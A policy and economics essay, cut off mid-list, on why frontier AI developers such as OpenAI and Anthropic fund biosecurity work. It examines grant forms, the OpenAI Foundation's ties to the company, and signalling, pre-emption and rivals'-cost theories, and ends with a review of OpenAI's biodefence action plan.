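# Why AI developers fund biosecurity: regulatory and reputational motives, and the gaps the money fills

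## What developers pay for, and the competing explanations

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, now fund protection against biological threats. These companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, support outbreak monitoring, policy research, tests of AI models and government laboratories. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI also makes grants. People disagree about what the money is for because the companies' own systems could make biological threats worse and governments are still deciding what to require of them. Critics say the funding lets developers influence the rules and look responsible, while defenders say it buys protection that no one else would pay for.

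In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to the nonprofit SecureBio. SecureBio will use the money to cut the time its outbreak monitoring takes from fourteen days to three, according to its *Building a three day early warning*. It also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological danger, so the grant might buy faster warning of a pandemic, goodwill from an organization that tests OpenAI's models, or both.

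### Why AI bears on biological risk

Deliberately starting an outbreak takes materials, equipment and the know-how to get through laboratory work that often fails. An AI model can help most with the know-how, by explaining a method, finding the fault in a failed experiment or proposing a new design. Vaccine researchers want the same help, so removing these abilities would also hinder their work. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* acknowledges that the company's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has both uses.

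People worry about different users of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI Foundation's head of AI resilience, stresses in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI could lower the barrier to designing a harmful pathogen. Hayley Severance of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works against nuclear and biological catastrophe, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to* that she is more concerned about skilled groups with good facilities. This difference affects what is worth funding, because a novice has to buy DNA from a seller, who can refuse, while a well-equipped laboratory may be able to make its own.

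Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The direct way to measure it is to set two groups the same task, give only one of them the model, and compare the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, so testers rely on cheaper model evaluations, such as exam-style question sets (benchmarks) and attempts to persuade a model to bypass its safeguards. In SecureBio's evaluations, frontier models now outscore every human expert it has tested, each in the expert's own field. It is less clear whether such scores carry over to a real laboratory. The Hewlett Foundation, a philanthropy that is not an AI developer, is paying a University of Virginia team to study that question, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

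Evaluation results have commercial consequences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* recounts that the company treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as its first model with "High" capability in biology under its own safety framework, which meant switching on stronger safeguards. Such judgements rest on evaluation norms, the accepted practices for what testers measure, who they are, how much access they get and which score counts as dangerous, and a developer has an interest in all of them.

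Two other defences, synthesis screening and outbreak detection, work outside the model. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist firms, and synthesis screening is how those firms check the order and the customer. Software that compares orders with a list of known dangerous sequences can miss a new design that is just as harmful but resembles nothing on the list. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which OpenAI supports with model access, is therefore building screening based on what a sequence would do. Outbreak detection has a similar weakness, because a test for known pathogens will not find an unknown one. Pathogen-agnostic detection avoids this by reading the genetic material in a wastewater sample or nasal swab without searching for particular pathogens.

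A bad evaluation result can delay a developer's product. But screening and detection don't test developers' products, and a law requiring screening would apply mainly to the firms that sell DNA.

### The forms the money takes

The simplest form of funding is a cash grant from the company. Scientific American reported that OpenAI picked 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants for a round of grants on spreading the benefits of AI. One of them, NTI, will use its award to study how experts can share information about AI-related biological threats across borders. OpenAI committed $1 million to the round, an average of about $71,000 per grantee. It also offered each grantee API credits, which are prepaid use of its models, worth up to $1 million, or about 14 times the average cash grant.

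Some of the largest headline figures consist of in-kind support, such as credits, computing power, model access and staff time. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a new British laboratory backed by "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that only the government's £100 million is money. OpenAI is to supply £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as model access, and Anthropic is to supply up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. The announcement named no director, site or start date.

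Model credits cannot pay a technician's wages. They cost the developer only what it costs to run the model, which may be well below the listed price, and they get the recipient used to the donor's product. But some in-kind support is hard to buy. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind to users it has vetted, and its Rosalind Biodefense programme sponsors access for outside groups that build defences. Access may be worth more to these groups than a small cash grant.

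Grants from a linked foundation are larger, at least in cash. The SecureBio grant alone is about seventeen times the cash in OpenAI's round of 14. It is part of a programme on which the OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, across several fields.

Developers also pay in three other ways:

- **Fees for testing.** A developer often pays the outside organisation that evaluates its model, so the examiner's income comes from the party under examination.
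- **Pooled industry funds.** The AI Safety Fund, which Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes, holds over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, and SecureBio is among its grantees.
- **Equity stakes.** OpenAI led a $15 million investment in the startup Red Queen Bio, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025), and its Startup Fund holds a share in Valthos, the subject of PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*.

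### How the OpenAI Foundation and the company fit together

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.

The Foundation legally controls the company and has the final say on the safety of the models whose risks its grants address. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them. This power comes from a special class of shares, Class N, under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. Under a commitment in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release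 of a model that the company's own risk thresholds would permit.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, though, depends on the company. At the restructuring it held 26% of OpenAI's shares, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) valued the shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and the rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The Foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million. A regulation that took 1% off the company's value would cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion, which is about eighty times the size of the SecureBio grant.

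Seven of the Foundation's eight directors at the restructuring also sat on the company's board, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee. OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would leave the company's board within a year. The company must also provide the Foundation with staff, models and services for free. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board decides how much is reasonable if the two disagree.

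OpenAI regards the close tie as an advantage, because a more valuable company means more money for charity. Critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) compare the OpenAI Foundation unfavourably with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls drug companies but has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that makes most large American foundations pay out 5% of their assets each year. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the company's board through the Class N stock. Such a sale would remove most of the Foundation's financial interest in light regulation,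 but it would still share directors with the company.

A Foundation grant therefore comes from an interested party, but it isn't simply company spending. The Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, and the staff who choose the grants may care only about pandemics.

### Four claims about the same money

A government that locates AI's biological risk in the models may regulate by testing and restricting them, while one that locates it in the world around them may screen DNA orders and watch for outbreaks. Developers bear most of the burden of model restrictions and little of the burden of the other measures. The first claim is that developers' spending shapes how regulators define the risk, because it funds the research, meetings and laboratories that inform officials. In its strong form, this is a charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered towards the industry's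 interests and away from the public's. The obvious places to look for capture are the biodefence action plan OpenAI publishes and the British laboratory it is supplying, which Stan reports will advise on regulating AI-designed medicines in partnership with the medicines regulator, though neither shows that anyone's judgement has shifted.

The second claim is that the spending sets evaluation norms. A regulator that needs a test will probably start from existing ones, and developers have helped to pay for many of those. One of the AI Safety Fund's aims is to standardise evaluations. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by its board chair Bret Taylor, lists independent testing and stronger industry standards in the same programme as biosecurity. In the developers' defence, somebody has to build the tests, and no one can run them without access to the models.

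A third group of critics thinks the money mainly signals responsibility. Catherine Bracy, who leads the nonprofit TechEquity, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation is "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Others called a $2 million OpenAI programme for research on AI harms "grantwashing", arguing that small grants compromise researchers and leave the biggest risks unaddressed. A gift only has to be noticed to work as a signal, regardless of whether the project it funds is any good.

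The last claim is that the money fills gaps by paying for useful work that would otherwise go unfunded, start later or stay smaller. This depends on what would have happened without the grant. OpenAI's 14 awards drew 400 applicants, which shows that many people wanted funding but not that the winners had no other way to get it.

Shaping definitions, setting norms and signalling responsibility are all forms of positioning, meaning spending that improves a developer's standing with regulators or the public, whether or not anyone intended it to. The definition leaves out intent because motive and effect are separate questions. Funding meant only to prevent pandemics may still make regulators friendlier, and a monitoring system may catch an outbreak even if the donor paid for it to get good press. Internal documents could establish a donor's motive without showing what effect the spending had.

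The four claims can also be true together. Suppose a developer pays for a trial of uplift that no one else would fund. Other testers copy the method, a ministry uses the trial's threshold in a new rule, and the developer mentions the trial in its press releases. All four claims would then be true of the same grant. We can tell how much each claim explains only if they predict different things.

| Claim | Choice of recipient | Timing | Publicity | Conditions | Policies the donor supports |
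|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes how regulators define the risk | Policy groups and laboratories close to government | Before or during rule-making | Aimed at officials | Some say over the agenda | Rules that put the burden outside the model |
| Sets evaluation norms | Testers and standards bodies | Before testing becomes compulsory | Technical reports and shared methods | Control over access, scope or publication | Tests that resemble its current practice |
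| Signals responsibility | Well-known names and popular causes | After bad news, or near a launch or political decision | Heavy, with the donor's name prominent | The right to announce the gift | Popular measures that cost it little |
| Fills gaps | Able groups short of other funding | When a need or shortfall appears | Enough to attract other funders | Limits on use of the money only | Public funding and binding rules, even at its own expense |

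Some of these columns are more useful than others. Timing is weak evidence because something political is nearly always happening in this field. Valthos announced its funding on October 24, 2025, four days before Delaware cleared OpenAI's restructuring, but startups raise money on their own schedule. Publicity is not much better evidence, because a sincere donor may publicize a grant in the hope that others will join in.

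PICO California, a community organising network, belongs to a coalition that campaigns against the Foundation's current structure. It received $450,000 from the Foundation with no limits on advocacy beyond ordinary charity law, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it would stay in the coalition. The grant did not buy PICO's silence, but even without such limits, a recipient that hopes for renewal may soften its criticism without being asked.

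The donor's policy positions are probably the best test of its motives, because some positions could hurt its business. A developer loses little by supporting compulsory DNA screening, but it risks a good deal by supporting compulsory outside testing of its models under a regulator that can block a release. Positioning alone would not easily explain a donor that consistently supported such testing. Even that support would not be conclusive, since a rich developer may welcome expensive rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

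## Theory: when protective spending also serves the donor

Economists have several models of how a company can gain from spending that also protects the public. The classic ones deal with job applicants, factory pollution and Sunday drinking laws, so they apply only partly to AI developers. They are still useful because each gives a condition that a grant must meet to serve the donor in the way the model describes.

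### Signalling

A regulator cannot directly see how careful a developer is, much as an employer cannot see how productive a job applicant will be. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when an employer can infer an applicant's productivity from their education. In its example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer and each worker in another is worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit costs a worker in the first group 1 and a worker in the second ½, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *k* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

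A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *k*, which is more than the basic wage of 1 only if *k* is below 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *k*/2, which is more than 1 if *k* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore sorts the workers perfectly. If the requirement is lower, everyone gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it. So a signal has to cost the worse type more than it costs the better type, and more than the reward is worth.

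A cash grant does not easily meet the first condition, because $17.2 million costs a careless developer as much as a careful one. But a careful developer that really worries about pandemics also values the project itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that it values the project at $10 million, so the grant's net cost is only $7.2 million. If the goodwill from the grant is worth between $7.2 million and $17.2 million, only the careful developer will give. If the goodwill is worth $100 million, both kinds of developer will give.

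A grant's value as a signal depends more on its size relative to what the donor could gain from it than on its size relative to the donor's budget. A small grant can be informative if the donor has little to gain. But when the potential gain is lighter regulation of a very large company, a grant of this size mostly shows that the donor is rich.

Some commitments would better distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer lets an outside tester hold back any model that fails, and that each delay costs $200 million. A careful developer that expects to fail 5% of the time faces an expected cost of $10 million, while a careless one that expects to fail 40% of the time faces $80 million. If the resulting trust is worth $50 million, only the careful developer will sign up. Support for binding outside tests is therefore strong evidence that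 a developer is careful.

Spence also describes a case in which everybody meets a requirement, so meeting it conveys no information, yet nobody dares to stop. Biosecurity programmes at the leading developers could easily end up like this. A regulator would learn very little from a developer having one, but a developer without one would look bad, so they would all keep funding them. The grants could still be good for the public even if they were worthless as signals. Spence's job-market example assumes that education is useless, whereas outbreak monitoring may catch an outbreak.

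The job-market model fits developers imperfectly in one respect, because its applicants enter the market only once, while developers deal with the same officials year after year. Those officials can check whether a developer kept last year's promises. Spence notes that for people who are in a market repeatedly, a reputation for reliable signals partly serves the purpose that signalling costs serve in his model. He also remarks that a student need not think of himself as signalling. The same is true of a grant-maker.

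### Pre-emption

A grant that reveals nothing about the donor might still make a law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that cut pollution voluntarily to prevent regulation. The companies first choose how much to cut. The public then decides whether to organise and push for a law, which takes money and effort. If people do organise, they and the companies lobby over how strict the law will be.

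Suppose the law people could expect to win is worth 100 units to them and organising a campaign costs 30, for a net gain of 70. If the companies voluntarily provide protection worth slightly more than 70, the public has no reason to campaign. People are no worse off than if they had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid both the stricter law and the political fight. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which such voluntary action leaves everyone better off, after accounting for the cost of influencing policy.

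The bargain depends heavily on the cost of organising. If a campaign costs 90, the companies need to offer only a little more than 10. Future pandemic victims are about as hard to organise as any group could be, since nobody knows who they are. On this logic, one would expect developers to offer the general public rather little. Biosecurity researchers and nonprofits are much better organised, and they also receive the grants.

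Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the idea on American data about toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more when the threat grew. That supports the claim that companies respond to political pressure, but those companies were cutting their own pollution, whereas a developer that pays for wastewater monitoring hasn't changed its model. The grant can pre-empt a rule on models only if people accept protection elsewhere as a substitute. A real worry about the SecureBio grant is that defences might replace safeguards in this way.

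The public can lose from pre-emption in ways that the simple version leaves out:

- People may overestimate the voluntary measure. If they think it is worth 70 and it is really worth 20, they give up a campaign that they should have fought.
- The developer may stop paying once the bill is dead. A factory rarely tears out a filter after installing it, but a grant programme can end with the financial year.
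- The money may make organising harder, for example if it goes to the experts who would otherwise have led the campaign.
- Officials may have been about to pass the law anyway, without any campaign.

Sometimes a voluntary scheme exists because a law could not pass. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) examines schemes in which a government offers companies technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier work had treated these as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. Lyon's model allows that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. A government that cannot pass a law on AI testing might likewise settle for a partnership with developers, and in that case it would be wrong to blame the partnership for the missing law.

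### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

So far the developer has wanted less regulation, but companies often want more. The economist Bruce Yandle discovered this when he began reviewing proposed rules for the US government in 1976. He expected industry to welcome his efforts to get rid of expensive rules, but some companies were afraid he would succeed. His 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because people who couldn't buy a legal drink would buy an illegal one.

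The two groups do not have to conspire, or even meet. The Baptists supply a respectable public reason, and they sincerely believe it. In biosecurity, the Baptists would be the scientists and nonprofits who worry about pandemics. Honest experts already disagree about where the main danger lies, so a developer could fund those who think it lies in DNA orders and slow outbreak detection. Officials would then hear those views more often, even though every expert was saying what they believed.

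The bootlegger analogy isn't perfect, since a developer makes no money when a DNA seller has to check its customers. The developer is more like a bar owner who pays for extra ambulances in the hope that the town will leave the bars alone. Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and people who apply it tend to find a bootlegger behind almost any law, because almost any law makes somebody richer.

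Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, are more precise about when a company gains from a rule that also applies to itself. They consider a large firm that sets the price in a market and a group of small rivals that follow it. A rule that raises the rivals' costs makes them produce less, so the price goes up. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, a sufficient condition is

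ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*)]

where ΔAC is the rise in the large firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in what it costs the rivals to produce one more unit, and *s* is the large firm's share of the market. The letter *e* stands for how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and *f* for how strongly the rivals expand. To put in some invented numbers, let *s* be 60%, *e* be 0.5 and *f* be 2.5. The expression in square brackets is then 1.5. A rule that adds $3 to the rivals' cost per unit lets the large firm charge $2 more, so it gains as long as the rule adds less than $2 to its own average cost.

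Salop and Scheffman's extreme case is a compulsory product standard that shuts rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm. In AI, an obvious candidate is a rule that every developer must watch for dangerous biological requests. It would cost some developers, including Anthropic, fairly little because they keep their best models on servers they control. Developers that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, could not comply however much they spent, because they never see what people do with their copies.

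The fixed costs of compliance also weigh most on small rivals, though an exemption for less capable models would remove most of that problem.

A rule that hurts a developer's rivals can still be worth having. Salop and Scheffman measure welfare by adding up the gains of customers and firms, which leaves out anybody who might die in a pandemic.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A proposed rule would cost a developer $500 million. The developer can give $10 million to an outbreak-detection project, which makes the rule slightly less likely, perhaps because legislators think somebody is dealing with the problem.

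Each percentage point by which the grant lowers the chance of the rule saves the developer an expected $5 million. The $10 million grant therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance by two points. At three points, it saves an expected $15 million, which is $5 million more than it cost.

Everyone else benefits from the project, but the rule becomes less likely. If the rule would be worth $2 billion to them, a drop of three percentage points in its probability costs them $60 million in expected value, so they gain overall only if the project is worth more than that to them. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, in millions of dollars.

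| Case | Change in chance of rule | Project's value to others | Rule's value to others | Developer's net gain | Others' net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant has no political effect | 0 | 40 | 2,000 | −10 | +40 | +30 |
| Modest project, good rule | −3 points | 40 | 2,000 | +5 | −20 | −15 |
| Excellent project, good rule | −3 points | 100 | 2,000 | +5 | +40 | +45 |
| Modest project, poor rule | −3 points | 40 | 300 | +5 | +31 | +36 |
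| Grant raises alarm | +1 point | 40 | 2,000 | −15 | +60 | +45 |

The developer gets the same $5 million in the second, third and fourth cases, although society loses in one and gains in the other two. We therefore can't infer that a grant hurt anyone from the fact that it served the donor. Whether it did depends on how good the project was and how good the rule would have been. People who think a proposed rule is foolish will not mind much if a grant helps to stop it.

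The developer also needs little influence for a grant to break even. A grant the size of SecureBio's would do so if it lowered the chance of a $500 million rule passing by about 3.4 percentage points. For a rule that took 1% off OpenAI's value, and so cost the OpenAI Foundation about $1.4 billion, the figure is about 1.2 points. A grant could be a good political investment without researchers being able to detect an effect that small, because a given law passes or fails only once and many other things affect the outcome.

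There are two reasons to doubt that developers do this calculation and act on it. First, the rule would also affect their competitors. If three developers each stand to lose $500 million, a three-point drop in the chance of the rule is worth $45 million to the group but only $15 million to each developer, so each would prefer that another paid for it. A $20 million grant would be worthwhile for the group but not for a developer funding it alone. Pre-emption should therefore show up more in pooled funds, such as the industry's AI Safety Fund, than in grants from one donor. Second, developers can also lobby. A grant for wastewater monitoring seems unlikely to be a better way to stop a rule than hiring another lobbyist, so a developer would probably choose the grant only if it also cared about the monitoring or its own reputation.

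### Which way would the bias run?

When a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug, readers know which result it wanted and can discount the findings accordingly. It is much harder to tell which findings an AI developer wants from research it funds on AI and biological weapons.

A finding that models give little uplift would help a developer argue against restrictions, but a finding of high risk can also be useful to it. Innes and Sam (2008) list opposite motives among the possible reasons companies cut pollution voluntarily. Voluntary action might discourage lobbying for tighter standards, or it might encourage tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. It might also lead to fewer inspections for the company.

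The argument over open-weight models in July 2026 shows how the high-risk direction might work. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials were considering restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of companies signed a letter defending open models. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused it of using safety to protect its business.

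Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement Anthropic published that month, denying that he had ever asked for a ban. He conceded that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal" and that such a ban would do nothing to stop attackers. He asked instead for compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for biological, cyber and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend). He also argued that biology may favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defences take years.

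Anthropic would face such testing too, which counts in its favour. The burden would probably be heavier for open-weight developers because, as Anthropic points out, safeguards on open models are difficult to apply and nobody can recall the weights after release. Masnick (2026) was unconvinced and, in a headline beginning *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their lead.

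Commercial interest doesn't explain the whole episode. OpenAI and Google also sell access to closed models and stood to gain from restrictions on open ones, yet both signed the letter after holding back at first. Three companies in much the same position took different sides, so something besides the business model must have mattered, whether conviction, public relations or the wish to keep Nvidia happy.

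Warnings about AI's dangers can also serve as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings help sell the technology, "intentional or not", because something powerful enough to end civilisation sounds easily capable of managing email. He accepts that the danger may be real. His argument seems to explain dramatic public warnings better than grants for wastewater sampling, which are unlikely to impress people choosing AI for office work.

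Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks all such stories are plainly false. He points out that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried, citing a survey of 1,580 of them in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. He also notes that Amodei was debating these dangers in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that the beliefs are sincere, at least in Amodei's case. It is weaker evidence about effects, because bootleggers-and-Baptists stories can hold even when the people involved are sincere. Someone who believes in a cause may later gain a financial interest in it and still believe in it.

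The most convenient finding for a closed developer might be that the raw abilities of AI models are dangerous but the developer's own safeguards work. That would burden open-weight rivals and reassure the developer's regulator. The developer's interest may also shift from month to month, towards findings of low risk when it is about to release a model and findings of high risk when a cheap competitor appears.

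Since readers can't correct for a bias of unknown direction, they have to rely on how a study limits its funders' influence. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether LLMs help novices with five laboratory tasks. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, and Sentinel Bio. Each had one representative on an advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered their plan before the participants began, which makes it harder to bias the result in either direction but doesn't stop a funder from choosing which questions get a trial.

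### Why the models do not settle motive

All of these models assume that companies pursue their own interests, and show that protective spending could serve those interests. They were not meant to test that assumption. A developer that cared only about preventing pandemics might make the same $10 million grant to the same group in the same month.

Customer demand can also give developers a selfish reason to spend money on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer whose business customers bear costs when its AI goes wrong. These customers will pay more for a safer model, so the developer invests in safety even when no law requires it. This could explain spending on a model's safeguards, but it doesn't easily explain grants for outbreak detection, because the people who benefit are mostly not customers and pay nothing for it.

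One could try to test for positioning as Maxwell and colleagues did for toxic chemicals, by checking whether spending rises with the threat of regulation. But only a handful of AI developers are donors, and they have made grants for only a few years. Worse, the threat of regulation has grown at the same time as AI models' biological abilities, and a sincere donor would respond to those abilities just as a calculating one would respond to the threat. The theory can show that a particular grant would have been worth making for selfish reasons, but not whether anyone made it for those reasons, because no theoretical model contains what the people involved knew and wanted.

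## What the developers' own documents say

Outsiders seldom hear unedited reasons from the people who approve these grants. Developers instead publish announcements, plans and programme pages. These documents are good evidence of what a developer has promised, because anyone can later check whether it kept its word. They also show how the developer would like officials to think about biological risk, which matters even if the writers believe every word. But they are poor evidence of motive, because a sincere donor and a calculating one would explain a pandemic grant in much the same terms.

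### The OpenAI Foundation's pledges

OpenAI announced on October 28, 2025, the day Delaware's attorney general cleared its restructuring, that the Foundation would put $25 billion into health research and "AI resilience", its name for work that reduces the risks of AI. A large charitable promise was an obvious answer to people who feared that the charity would lose out in the restructuring. The timing was also natural because the Foundation's stake in the company had just been settled.

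The $25 billion promise is looser than OpenAI's written commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, which cover matters such as who can halt a release. It has no timetable. As of December 2025 the Foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025), and in 2026 Zaremba was still promising it for "the years ahead". At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend it. The sum was about 19% of the value of the Foundation's shares at the restructuring.

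On March 24, 2026, the Foundation promised at least $1 billion within a year. Taylor divided it among life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, and explained that some of it counts towards the $25 billion, so the two figures should not be added. One billion dollars is about 0.7% of the value of the Foundation's shares at the end of 2025. The 5% payout rule, from which the Foundation is exempt, would have required about $7 billion. That comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation was still looking for an executive director.

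The Foundation's two main statements give no budget for biosecurity. Taylor listed it as one of three starting points within AI resilience, along with children's safety and the safety of AI models, and Zaremba later added cybersecurity as a fourth. Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but he did not name the recipients or break the total down by area. The best-documented biosecurity grant is SecureBio's $17.2 million, equal to about 13% of that total.

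Zaremba says the bio-resilience programme is meant to fund work that makes it harder for malicious people to get the expertise, equipment and materials for a biological weapon, helps to spot new outbreaks early, and improves protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments. He wants to favour pathogen-agnostic measures, because AI could help people create many different threats. The Foundation is not simply repeating the company's message, since Zaremba is more open about AI as a source of danger than OpenAI is in its biodefence plan, where it stresses that many biological challenges have nothing to do with AI.

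In the essay, Zaremba still places most of the safety work outside the model. He recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the alignment problem, and says the Foundation now regards that as only part of what is needed. He compares AI to fire and electricity, which societies made safer with hydrants, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies and building codes. Some of those protections were compulsory, but his list of what AI will require includes independent research, public infrastructure, industry coordination and new fields of expertise, and not legislation. He does call for independent institutions to evaluate models, which a donor who only wanted to draw attention away from the models would probably not mention.

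The essay also makes a weaker case for gap-filling in biosecurity than in cybersecurity. Zaremba explains that large companies can handle their own cybersecurity and that the Foundation will concentrate on organisations with less money. He explains why the biosecurity work is needed, but not why other funders would fail to pay for it.

The backgrounds of the Foundation's staff bear on how independent its judgement is likely to be. Zaremba, who oversees the biosecurity money, co-founded OpenAI. He therefore has long ties to the company, but he also knows its technology better than most grant-makers could. Anna Makanju, who leads the Foundation's work with civil society, was previously a vice president at OpenAI. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the life sciences programme, came from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in grants.

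### The biodefence action plan

OpenAI published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a plan with five actions, on June 4, 2026, and filed it under Global Affairs, its heading for policy work. Six days earlier, it had launched its Rosalind Biodefense access programme and filed that announcement under headings that include Product. OpenAI thus presented much the same activity as a product for laboratories and as a policy agenda for governments.

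| Action | What OpenAI offers | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Equip defenders | Access to GPT-Rosalind and later biology models for vetted groups, with a separate route for governments | Nothing specific |
| Speed up vaccines and treatments | Model access and help for expert research teams | Name the priority threats, pay for places to check results, and strengthen manufacturing and delivery |
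| Build earlier warning | Support for systems that look for unusual signals in genetic, clinical, farm and environmental data | Help to define the tasks and provide places to test the tools |
| Improve diagnosis and response | Help with diagnostic tests, planning and disease modelling, and with measures such as clean air | Use exercises to find out where AI helps and where people must check it |
| Measure the effects | Evaluations, pilot projects and shared benchmarks | Check results and help to define the benchmarks |

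OpenAI's plan commits no specific sum of money and sets no deadlines. OpenAI says people should judge its work by outcomes such as earlier warning and faster scientific response, but it sets no targets for them. It asks governments to fund testing facilities, support spare manufacturing capacity and modernise procurement, which together would cost a good deal of public money. Faster procurement would help agencies in an emergency and also make it easier for them to buy from OpenAI.

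OpenAI's plan does not ask governments to pass a law, restrict models or make testing compulsory, and it mentions synthesis screening only as part of a wider system that needs improving. This roughly fits the claim that developers' spending steers regulators' attention away from models. But the omission is weak evidence, because a company might reasonably leave its views on AI regulation out of a plan about vaccines and outbreak detection.

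OpenAI's definition of biological threats is stronger evidence of how it frames the problem. A footnote defines them as natural outbreaks, accidental releases and the deliberate misuse of biological agents or of information. Under that definition, AI misuse is one hazard among many, and much of what a health ministry does counts as a response to biological threats. OpenAI also assumes that biological capabilities will keep spreading, and plans to build the best defensive tools with trusted partners before less responsible people can use similar capabilities for harm. None of the plan's five actions is to hold back the capabilities themselves, although OpenAI does promise safeguards and access controls.

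The fifth action matters most for the claim about evaluation norms. OpenAI writes that its work "will include" shared benchmarks, and that governments, national laboratories, standards bodies and others "can help" to define them. It therefore assumes that it will help set the tests for products like its own, though not alone. It also promises to keep supporting independent evaluations by "trusted" biosecurity organisations and government institutes. It does not explain who decides which organisations are trusted, or whether a bad result from one of them would delay a release.

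OpenAI also wants evaluations to cover "both sides of the ledger", meaning the harm a model could help to cause and the good it could do for defenders. A regulator who accepted this might approve a model that gave dangerous uplift if its benefits were large enough. Weighing benefits against harms is sensible in principle, as it is with drugs. But a developer can give a model to vetted defenders without releasing it to everyone, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind. The benefits to those defenders therefore support restricted access and should not count in favour of a general release.

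Rosalind Biodefense is the most concrete part of the plan. It offers selected groups free use of GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's programming interface, as described in OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, plus help with launching what they build. Three larger institutions are also working with OpenAI:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, is studying how the company's tools might help its scientists to interpret data and choose better candidates for treatments.
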